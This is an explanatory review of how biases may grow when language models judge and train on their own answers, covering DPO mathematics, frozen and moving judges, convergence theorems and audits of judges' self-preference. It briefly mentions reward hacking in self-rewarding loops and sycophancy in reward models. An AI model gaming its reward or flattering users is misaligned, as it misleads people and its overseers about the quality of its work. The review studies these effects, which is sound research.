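# How biases grow when a language model repeatedly judges and trains on its own answers

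## How a model trains on its own judgements

Pretraining teaches a large language model to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further on smaller sets of examples so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Much of this later training uses comparisons. In the standard method, human annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers of that kind more probable. In self-rewarding training, the model does the judging. It writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on the preferences those scores imply. The updated model then repeats the cycle. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) named the method and set out its usual form.

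The model is called the *policy* when it writes answers and the *judge* when it scores them. One cycle of writing, judging and training is a *round* (many papers call it an iteration). Using the model as its own judge saves human labour, but it also creates a feedback loop. If the judge slightly favours long answers, flattering ones or ones in its own style, that bias shapes the training data, and the model trained on those data becomes the judge in the next round. Over several rounds the bias might grow, level off or fade, depending a good deal on how the developers set up the loop.

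### Preference pairs

The unit of data is the preference pair: one prompt and two answers, a winner and a loser. Comparisons are often easier to collect than model answers written by experts, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. To train on them, one needs some account of how preferences arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

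$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two equally good answers each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to human preference pairs, freeze it, and train the language model to score highly on it. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from its starting version. Self-rewarding training does not use a separate reward model.

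### The model as judge

An ordinary language model can act as a judge if its prompt contains instructions for judging, the user's question, and one or two answers. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known example from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt contains instructions to compare the answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities. It also includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, because these can bias the judge.

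Yuan and colleagues had their judge score one answer at a time, adding up points to a maximum of five. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question and the third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth requires, among other things, that the answer be well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. The fifth goes to an expert, engaging answer without superfluous material. Because the top two points depend partly on style, even a judge that follows the rubric faithfully will favour some styles over others.

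The wording of such a prompt strongly affects how well the model's judgements match human ones. Before any self-rewarding training, a Llama 2 model with the additive rubric agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. With a different five-point prompt that described each grade as a separate option, the same model agreed on 26.6%, and its rank correlation with the human order was slightly negative.

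A model's scores for the same answer can also vary each time it judges. A common remedy, which the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes, is to sample several judgements and average them. Averaging reduces random variation but does not remove a bias that all the judgements share.

### Direct preference optimization

The training step in most of this work is direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues. It takes preference pairs and adjusts the policy directly, by making a loss as small as possible. For a single pair the loss is

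$$\ell(x,y_w,y_l) = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the loss for the whole training set is the average over its pairs. The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.
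- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the *reference model*, a fixed copy that stays unchanged while the training runs.
- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of these two probabilities. It is above 1 if the model in training finds the answer more probable than the reference model does.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the method holds the policy to the reference model.
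- $\sigma$ is the squeezing function from above, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

At the start of training, the policy is usually identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training then makes a winning answer 20 times as probable as it was and the losing answer one-twentieth as probable, the two logarithms become about 3 and −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.44.

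Each DPO step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and it gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders contrary to the label. The labels are DPO's only information about quality, so if the judge mislabels a pair that the policy orders correctly, that pair gets more weight.

The mathematics behind DPO also yields a second judge. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the aim of RLHF, high reward with a penalty for drift, and show that the best possible policy for a reward $r$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a normalising term $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

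$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it drops out of every comparison. The remaining term, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the *implicit reward*. It is high when training has made an answer more probable than it was under the reference model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used it to judge answers. In each round they sampled answers from the latest policy, corrected the implicit rewards for length, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

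The two judges inside a single model can disagree about as often as they would by chance. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds and compared the verdicts of its rubric prompt with those of its implicit reward. On newly generated pairs, the two disagreed 49.5% of the time in the first round and 52.5% in the third. At least one of the judges must have been poor, but the disagreement does not show which. The model was also small, and Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, suspect that prompted judging may only work in larger models.

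### One round, step by step

Yuan and colleagues started from the pretrained 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which they call $M_0$. Before the loop could run, the model had to learn to answer prompts and to judge answers. For answering, they took 3,200 human-written examples from the Open Assistant dataset, choosing only first turns in English that people had ranked highest. For judging, they built 1,775 examples from the same dataset, which holds several human answers to each prompt and a human ranking of them. A model trained on the answering examples justified and scored these answers, and the researchers kept a judgement only if its ordering matched the human one. They then trained $M_0$ on both sets with supervised learning to produce $M_1$.

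When the researchers left out the judging examples, the model often failed to give its scores in the required format, and the scores it did give typically converged on 4. Answers with equal scores can't form a pair, so this version of the loop produced only 541 usable pairs in its first round.

From $M_1$ onwards, a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the human examples. The current model samples four answers to each prompt, scores each answer three times from 0 to 5 with the rubric, and the three scores are averaged. The highest-scoring answer becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser; if their scores are equal, the prompt is dropped. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ then trains the current model on the pairs. The first pass produced 3,964 pairs and turned $M_1$ into $M_2$. In the second pass, $M_2$ wrote and scored the answers, which gave 6,942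 pairs and produced $M_3$. The paper's three iterations include the initial supervised training, so the model trained on its own judgements only twice.

For example, a user might write, "The basil on my windowsill keeps wilting. What should I do?" The model samples four answers and judges each one three times.

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: three sentences of sound advice on watering and cold glass | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
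| B: the same advice at four times the length, with headings and a compliment to the user | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| C: general remarks about basil in Italian cooking | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 |
| D: advice to leave the pot standing in water | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |

The training set includes B as the winner and C as the loser, but not A or D. The label is correct, since B is more useful than C, and a human checking the pair would not object to it. But B beat A only on presentation, so a judge's bias can enter the training data even when every label is correct. DPO then raises the probability of whatever distinguishes B from C, including the headings, the compliment and the length as well as the relevance, because the pair doesn't show which of these made B more useful.

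The pair also omits the size of the gap between the scores. If the four averages had been 4.33, 4.33, 4.00 and 4.00, the loop would still have made a pair, and DPO would have treated that gap of a third of a point the same as the gap of more than three points between B and C. When answers are nearly equal in quality, a small bias in the judge is enough to decide which one is labelled better.

### The hope and the worry

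In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is only as good as the human data it was trained on. Yuan and colleagues wanted to remove that limit. Judging an answer is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions may also get better at judging, and then supply better pairs for the next round. They call this "a kind of virtuous circle". Their pairs contain almost nothing resembling a judging task, so any gain in judging has to come as a side effect. They reported higher win rates, closer agreement with human rankings and longer answers over the rounds. They called the work preliminary, expected the improvement to level off in realistic use, and left open whether reward hacking (raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure) can occur in the loop.

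Wang and colleagues object that nothing in self-rewarding training guarantees accurate labels, so repeating it may accumulate whatever bias the judge has. They write human feedback, AI feedback and self-rewarding training as one loss with a labelling function $z$, which is 1 if the first answer of a pair wins and 0 if the second does. The methods differ only in where $z$ comes from. If it comes from the model's own implicit reward, the label is always the one that minimises the model's current DPO loss, so training strengthens the preference the model already had. Wang and colleagues attribute this bias to overconfidence, because the procedure forces a firm verdict even on answers of similar quality. They offer the accumulation of bias only as a hypothesis to explain why small models stop improving after several rounds.

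### What counts as bias, and as growth

A judge has a *bias* when its preferences depart systematically from a stated standard. Random errors in both directions are noise, and a preference for long answers is not in itself a bias, because the longer answer is often better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model judges, uses human labels as its standard and defines length bias as how much more often the judge prefers the longer of two answers than humans do. If people choose the longer answer in 55% of comparisons and the judge does so in 65%, the bias is 10 percentage points. *Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above other text of equal quality. To measure it, the benchmark calculates how much more the judge favors text from its own model family than the human labels do, then subtracts the same excess among six control judges. The subtraction removes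 the effect of whatever makes that text attractive to model judges in general.

The standard used to measure a judge's bias can itself be biased. Chen and colleagues think human annotators probably favour wordy answers, and a judge that copied such annotators perfectly would show no length bias by this measure. In mathematics, judgements can be checked against an answer key, which is a firmer standard.

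*Cumulative growth* is a rise that continues over rounds. If a judge's length bias is 4 points before training and 7, 10 and 13 after the next three rounds, it is growing cumulatively. If it goes from 4 to 10 and stays there, training has shifted it only once. Telling these apart takes several measurements on a fixed scale, and two rounds of self-judged training, as in the original experiment, are barely enough. Formal definitions do not always make this distinction. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) counts a trait as amplified if its score, out of 100, is at least 15 points above that of the first trait-bearing model at any cycle from the fourth onwards. A single early jump that persisted would meet this definition, so it is also necessary to look at how the score changes from cycle to cycle.

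### Frozen and moving judges

Yuan and colleagues' judge is the policy itself, so it is a *moving judge* that changes every round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) links the judge and policy even more closely in its theoretical analysis, where the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current policy.

A *frozen judge* stays the same over all rounds. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran DPO repeatedly with a frozen reward model trained on human preferences. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) trains a policy against a frozen judge that had learned from 262,834 judging examples. A frozen judge can still be biased. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and overconfidence.

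If the judge is frozen, its bias cannot grow, but the policy's answers can still get longer every round because each round again selects answers the judge scores highly. If the judge changes between rounds, both its bias and the policy's answers can change, and measuring only the answers will not distinguish the two changes.

### Continued and restarted training

Yuan and colleagues trained $M_3$ from $M_2$, so every change to the weights carried over. Xu and colleagues started both of their iterations from the same supervised model, so the first iteration could affect the second only through the new training pairs.

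The choice of reference model is related but separate. Chen and colleagues use the last round's model, as does *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). The DPO penalty then applies to the change made in each round, not to the total change from the original model. If each of three rounds makes a phrase 20 times as probable, the phrase ends up 8,000 times as probable, but the penalty in each round reflects only a factor of 20. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also trains repeatedly on the model's own judgements, but it keeps the initial model as the reference throughout, so the penalty covers the total change. Yuan and colleagues do not name their reference model, so it is harder to tell which change their penalty covers.

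Roe and colleagues directly compared continued training with restarted training. Their reference model is always the checkpoint that a cycle starts from, so restarting resets both the weights and the reference, and the comparison cannot show which of the two matters.

### Labels with and without an outside check

Some loops take their labels from something the model cannot influence. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and the correctness of the final answer guides the choice of winners and losers. The reasoning steps are not checked. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, human rankings helped train the first judge but were not used in later labelling. An outside model still had some influence: the researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 training steps and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare successive checkpoints to decide when to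 stop.

An outside check can also be used only for measurement. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems without seeing the answer key. Zhou compared the judgements with the key to measure how often they were right, but in this run the key never entered a prompt or a training label. A control run used the same algorithm and data, but its labels came from the key instead of the judge, so that any difference between the two runs would come from the judging.

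## What the mathematics predicts: growth, stability or decay

Whether a bias compounds depends largely on which model serves as the reference in each round and whether the judge changes along with the policy. A short calculation covers both factors and shows where growth would come from if each round reached the best possible policy for its reward. Real rounds fall short of that ideal in ways that matter.

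### One ideal round

On a logarithmic scale, Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best policy becomes a simple sum:

$$\log\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Suppose that the answers to a prompt come in two kinds, long and short, that both are equally good, and that the judge gives every long answer the same small bonus $\Delta$. Let $p$ be the share of long answers. Every long answer gets the same bonus, so the sum also holds for the long answers taken together. Subtracting the corresponding sum for the short answers removes $\log Z(x)$ and gives

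$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

The quantity $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is called the log-odds. It is 0 when the two kinds are equally common, 1 at a share of 73% and 2 at 88%. An ideal round adds $\Delta/\beta$ to the log-odds, whatever the starting share.

Because $\beta$ is usually small, a small bias in the judge can have a large effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a bonus of 0.05 for long answers adds 0.5 to their log-odds and raises their share from 50% to 62%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge with that bonus picks the long answer in only 51.2% of comparisons, so an audit of a few hundred comparisons would probably miss the bias.

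### Repeating the round

The first case is a frozen judge. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, it adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a long answer. The log-odds rise from 0 to 1.5 after three rounds, at which point 82% of the answers are long. If every round uses the original model as its reference, the share stays at 62% however many rounds are run, because each round solves the same problem.

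*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general result about this kind of accumulation. If a reward model decides which of a generative model's samples go into its next training set, repeated retraining maximises the expected reward. This is desirable only if the reward is a good one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies the opposite case, where someone curates the samples against users' wishes, and finds that the loop is vulnerable when the curation correlates negatively with what users value.

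Suppose the judge is the model's own implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ the original. This reward is zero before any training, so the first bias must come from elsewhere, perhaps from human labels that slightly favour length. If those labels add 0.5 to the log-odds of long answers, the implicit reward then gives long answers a bonus of $0.5\beta$, which adds another 0.5 in the next round. If each round uses the last model as its reference, the total shift doubles every round. The second round brings the log-odds to 1.0, which doubles the judge's bonus, so the third round adds 1.0 and brings them to 2.0, or 88% long answers.

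With the original model as reference, another ideal round of training with the same judge leaves the policy unchanged, because a policy is already the best possible one for its own implicit reward (a lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026).

Chen and colleagues use an implicit reward that compares the latest model with the one just before it. This reward reflects only the last step, so in the ideal case training on it would produce another step of the same size. The bias would therefore grow by equal amounts each round, as it does with a frozen judge.

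| Judge | Reference in each round | Long answers after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Last model | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| Implicit reward against the original, from round 2 | Last model | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| Implicit reward against the previous model, from round 2 | Last model | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| Frozen | Original model | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Implicit reward against the original, from round 2 | Original model | 62% | 62% | 62% |

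These numbers illustrate the formula and do not forecast any actual run. They assume that each round reaches its optimum, that samples are unlimited, that the labels record the size as well as the direction of the judge's preference, and that the judge and the training step use the same $\beta$. If the $\beta$ in the implicit reward were twice the one in training, the shift would double each round even with the original model as reference.

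Steady growth and doubling are hard to tell apart after three rounds, but after six the log-odds would be 3 with steady growth and 16 with doubling. Percentages can also make steady growth look as if it is slowing. With a frozen judge and the previous round's model as the reference, the share of long answers rises by 12 points, then 11, then 9, although the log-odds rise by the same amount each time. A curve that flattens in percentages is therefore weak evidence that the bias has stopped growing.

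### When a shift levels off or fades

The cases in the table are extremes, and a single equation covers them and the settings in between. Let $d_t$ be the shift in log-odds from the original model after round $t$. Then

$$d_{t+1} = (a+g)\,d_t + b$$

Here $a$ is the share of the drift penalty that the developers attach to the previous model, with the rest attached to the original model. The constant $b$ is a push that does not depend on earlier training, such as a frozen judge's bonus divided by $\beta$. The number $g$ measures how strongly the policy's shift feeds back into the judge's scores. It is 0 for a frozen judge and 1 for the implicit reward measured against the original model.

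If $a+g$ is above 1, the shift compounds. If $a+g$ is 1, the shift grows by $b$ each round, or stays constant if $b$ is zero. If $a+g$ is between 0 and 1, the shift levels off at $b/(1-a-g)$. With a frozen judge, half the penalty on each model and $b = 0.5$, the log-odds approach 1.0, so the share of long answers settles at 73%. If the developers then replaced the judge with an unbiased one, the remaining shift would halve every round.

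Decay is harder to get when the whole penalty is attached to the last model ($a = 1$). With no constant push, the shift then fades only if $g$ is negative, meaning that the judge's preference for long answers weakens as the policy produces more of them. The theory gives no value for $g$ when the judge works from a written rubric, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, so researchers have to measure it by testing the judge after each round.

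The constant push can also arise without a judge. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats repeated self-training as iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the output of the one before. If the model's learning approximates Bayesian inference, a classical result by Griffiths and Kalish implies that its prior biases get steadily stronger. Passing more text from one generation to the next (the experiments use 50,000 passages) slows this but does not stop it.

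Real data can keep a retraining loop stable. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* includes stability results for retraining that uses some real data at every step. A stable loop can still shift away from the real data's distribution. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* points out that this distribution is no longer a fixed point of the loop once someone curates the synthetic data by preference.

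Chen and colleagues try to weaken the push in two ways. They mix human preference pairs from the first DPO run into every later round, and they subtract a length penalty from the implicit reward. Without the penalty, the winners in their first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. With a suitable penalty, they were 21 characters shorter. In the equation, the penalty amounts to cancelling the push towards length, which has to be done again each round because the judge has changed.

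### Either-or labels

The calculation so far assumes that each label records how strongly the judge prefers one answer. Standard DPO records only which answer won, so the shift toward long answers depends on how often they win. If they win 55% of comparisons with equally good short answers, the ideal shift in log-odds is $\log(0.55/0.45)/\beta$, which is 2.0 at $\beta = 0.1$. One round would raise the share of long answers from 50% to 88%.

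If the favored answers win every time, the ideal shift toward them is infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that a preference with probability 1 implies an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model, so the ideal policy never gives the losing answer. This holds for any $\beta$, although a larger $\beta$ can slow the approach to that end point.

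This means the reassuring rows of the table no longer hold. If two answers differ only in length, an implicit reward that favours long answers marks the longer one as the winner every time, whether the bias is 0.5 or 0.005. Returning to the original model then gives no protection in the ideal case, because a single round already moves the policy entirely to the long answer. In practice, answers differ in much besides length, the judge's scores are noisy, and developers stop training long before the optimum, so how far a round moves the policy depends a good deal on the learning rate and the stopping point, which the formula leaves out.

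The probability also may not end up on the winners. The DPO loss only compares the winner with the loser, so both can become less probable as long as the loser falls further. In a simplified setting where no answer occurs in more than one pair, Fisch and colleagues prove that some of the policies with the lowest possible loss put nearly all their probability on answers that never appeared in the training data. A loop trained on long winners could in principle drift towards answers that its judge has never scored. Fisch and colleagues propose training on graded scores instead, so that differences in the policy's implicit reward match differences in an explicit reward.

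### The sharpening analysis

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of how training a model on its own reward could improve it. Such training cannot create information that the model lacks, but it can make existing knowledge easier to reach. Finding the most probable complete answer can be computationally very hard, whereas computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A model may therefore be better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. The paper uses the term *sharpening* for training that moves probability towards answers with a high self-reward.

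For their theorems they choose the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the whole answer under the starting model, $\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$. Put into the formula for an ideal round, this gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

One ideal round therefore multiplies the log-odds between any two answers by $1+1/\beta$, which is 11 at $\beta = 0.1$, and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. If a prompt has only two possible answers and the model gives one of them 52.5% of the time, a single ideal round raises that to 75%.

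How much data this takes depends on the *coverage coefficient*, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's favourite answer:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{\star}(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the favourite answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs more samples as this coefficient grows. Sampling many answers per prompt and fine-tuning on the most probable one nearly matches that lower bound. A version of DPO with graded labels needs only two answers per prompt, but its guarantee also requires a clear gap between the favourite and the runner-up.

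Whether sharpening helps is an empirical question, and the evidence was fairly encouraging. In tests of seven models on six tasks, sampling 50 answers and keeping the one with the highest probability often gave better accuracy than greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at each step. For one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to mathematics problems had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. The theorems do not depend on that correlation and would hold equally for a model whose most probable answers were wrong. They cover one round with a fixed self-reward.

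Log-probability also has its own length bias, opposite to the one in the worked example. Every additional token multiplies the probability of an answer by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score lower. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are long, spread evenly over 100 versions, and 40% are short, spread evenly over 10. Each short answer is then more probable than any long one, and an ideal round with $\beta = 1$ cuts the share of long answers from 60% to 18%.

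*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in training. When the researchers rewarded a small Qwen3 model for the probability of its whole answer, its answers became far too short. A theorem about this reward therefore doesn't explain why a judge with a rubric might favour long answers.

### The guarantees for many rounds

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the sharpening analysis to repeated rounds. In each round the reward is the log-probability under the current policy, the last model serves as the reference, and training fits graded reward differences by least squares. In the ideal case the log-odds are multiplied by $1+1/\beta$ in every round. (One equation in the paper writes the penalty weight as $1/\beta$ where the loss and the proofs use $\beta$; the second convention is the one followed here.)

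The starting model affects the prediction through its *policy condition number* $\kappa_0$, another name for the coverage coefficient. This number can be very large. For example, a model that gives its most likely next token a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps gives the complete answer made of those tokens a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

The theorem for a single round is a lower bound on failure. For some hard problems, whatever the algorithm,

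$$P\left[\pi_1(y_1^{\star}\mid x)\le \tfrac12\right] \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Failure here means the new model gives its own most likely answer $y_1^{\star}$ a probability of at most one half. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from, and $\gtrsim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. So a very uncertain starting model cannot reliably become confident in one round without a great deal of data.

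For $T$ rounds, the paper proves an upper bound. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the chance that the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

$$\frac{S + D_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad D_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The bound rests on these assumptions and definitions:

- The ideal policy must be among the models that the training can reach.
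- The parameter $\beta$ must be no larger than roughly $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples that is 0.01, so an ideal round raises every probability to the power of 101.
- The *minimum confidence* $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its favourite answer, over all prompts and all rounds. It must be above zero.
- The *margin* $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, again over all prompts and rounds.
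- The number $\delta$ sets how much probability may remain on other answers.

The term $D_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. According to *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, this explains why repetition overcomes a poor start and matches experiments in which performance rises quickly and then flattens.

The definition of $c$ weakens that reading considerably. Because $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including round 0, it can be no higher than the starting model's confidence on any prompt. So $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, and the decaying term is never larger than the constant term $1/\sqrt c$ beside it. Further rounds can therefore at best halve the bound, and the starting model's weakness remains in the formula through $c$. The paper's condition for how many rounds it takes to suppress the starting model, $T \gtrsim \log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$, holds for every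 $T$ because the numerator is never positive. A theorem whose $c$ left out the early rounds might avoid the problem, but it would need its own proof.

The bound can also be uninformative at realistic sizes. For the 100-token answer above and $n = 3{,}964$, the number of pairs in Yuan and colleagues' first self-judged pass, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is at least 3. Unless the margin is unusually large, the upper limit on the probability then exceeds 1. The paper also notes that its analysis extends to linear softmax models, a simple class, but not to full transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

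### A judge with a wrong taste

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model starts with 60% on the wrong one. The reward is the model's own log-probability, so the wrong answer also gets the higher reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an ideal round raises the wrong answer to 98.9%, and after the next round the right answer has almost no probability left. This run satisfies the theorem's assumptions, because confidence never falls below 60% and the margin is positive from the start. The theorem also counts it as a success, because the final model gives nearly all its probability to the answer that the model itself rates highest.

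The theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* limits how often the model remains undecided, regardless of whether the answer it favours is correct. In the ideal case, the favourite answer after the last round is the same as before the first, so the starting model's influence on which answer is favoured, which is what matters for bias, never fades. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a flawed model from amplifying its biases, although the paper describes it as a safeguard against this. The paper comes close to conceding the point when it explains that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference.

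He and colleagues prove a similar convergence result but draw a more cautious conclusion. In their setting, the model answers a problem many times and earns a reward whenever it gives the most frequent answer. If the previous round's policy serves as the reference, an ideal round adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of that answer. If the most frequent answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, the policy converges on it, whether or not it is correct.

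They checked this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the preference the model already had. On the other three, the model's answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Errors can also spread to problems where the most frequent answer was initially correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on true labels, on majority-vote labels, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones masked. With unmasked votes, performance improved early and then declined rapidly, while masking the errors kept it stable. The accuracy of the votes fell continually before the decline. It would have stayed constant if the most frequent answer to every problem had stayed fixed, as the convergence theorem assumes. Training on some wrong answers apparently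 made the majority answer wrong on other problems.

Majority votes and log-probabilities are much simpler judges than a model that reads an answer and scores it against a rubric. The analysis by He and colleagues explicitly excludes general self-rewarding methods such as Yuan and colleagues'. A rubric judge's score need not follow the answer's probability, so it might correct the policy's bias towards its most probable answer. But the judge might also share the policy's biases, in which case the loop has the same problem and it is harder to see.

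## Audits of model judges: do they favour their own text?

A judge could share with the policy a preference for the model's own text, and many researchers have looked for this bias. They give a judge texts by several authors and compare its verdicts with some standard of quality. Nobody trains on these verdicts, so the audits measure the bias a loop might start with but don't show whether it would grow.

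### Recognition and preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether a model prefers its own text because it recognises it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, which also contain human-written summaries. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one of its own and one by another model or a person. They measured self-preference by asking the model which summary was better, and self-recognition by asking which one it had written. Each score is the probability that the model gives to its own summary, averaged over the two orders of presentation. The averaging was necessary because reversing the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

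GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two stronger models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The study had no human ratings of quality, but it could detect bias by comparing the judges. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are unbiased and agree that GPT-4's summary is better in 60% of pairs, GPT-4 prefers its own text 60% of the time and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 40%, which adds up to 100%. In the study, the two rates added up to more than 100% for every pair of models.

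The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using pairs of summaries from 500 articles, to test whether self-recognition causes self-preference. The models' recognition accuracy rose above 90%. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference increased linearly with self-recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated properties, such as length or the number of vowels, followed the same linear trend.

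Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for a causal link, though they accept that a correlation cannot prove one. Both scores are probabilities of choosing one of two options, and the fine-tuning made these probabilities more extreme. Any training that has this effect might move both scores together, even without a causal link.

### Predictable text

A model could also favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the text is easy for it to predict. The usual measure of this is *perplexity*. For an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens it is

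$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among four equally likely ones. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for it, since it mostly writes what it finds probable.

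Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, each with answers from two models and a human vote between them. They grouped the answer pairs by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the votes. Four of the six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, these four treated their own answers and other models' answers about equally. Several newer Llama models also responded more strongly to perplexity than people did. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference in their study, so they could not test the explanation on it.

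*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4, using perplexities from the older GPT-3. GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than expert annotators did. It also tended to give lower ratings when the source document had high perplexity, although the experts' ratings showed no such relation. This part of the effect is hard to defend as good judgement, because the predictability of a source doesn't indicate how well someone summarised it.

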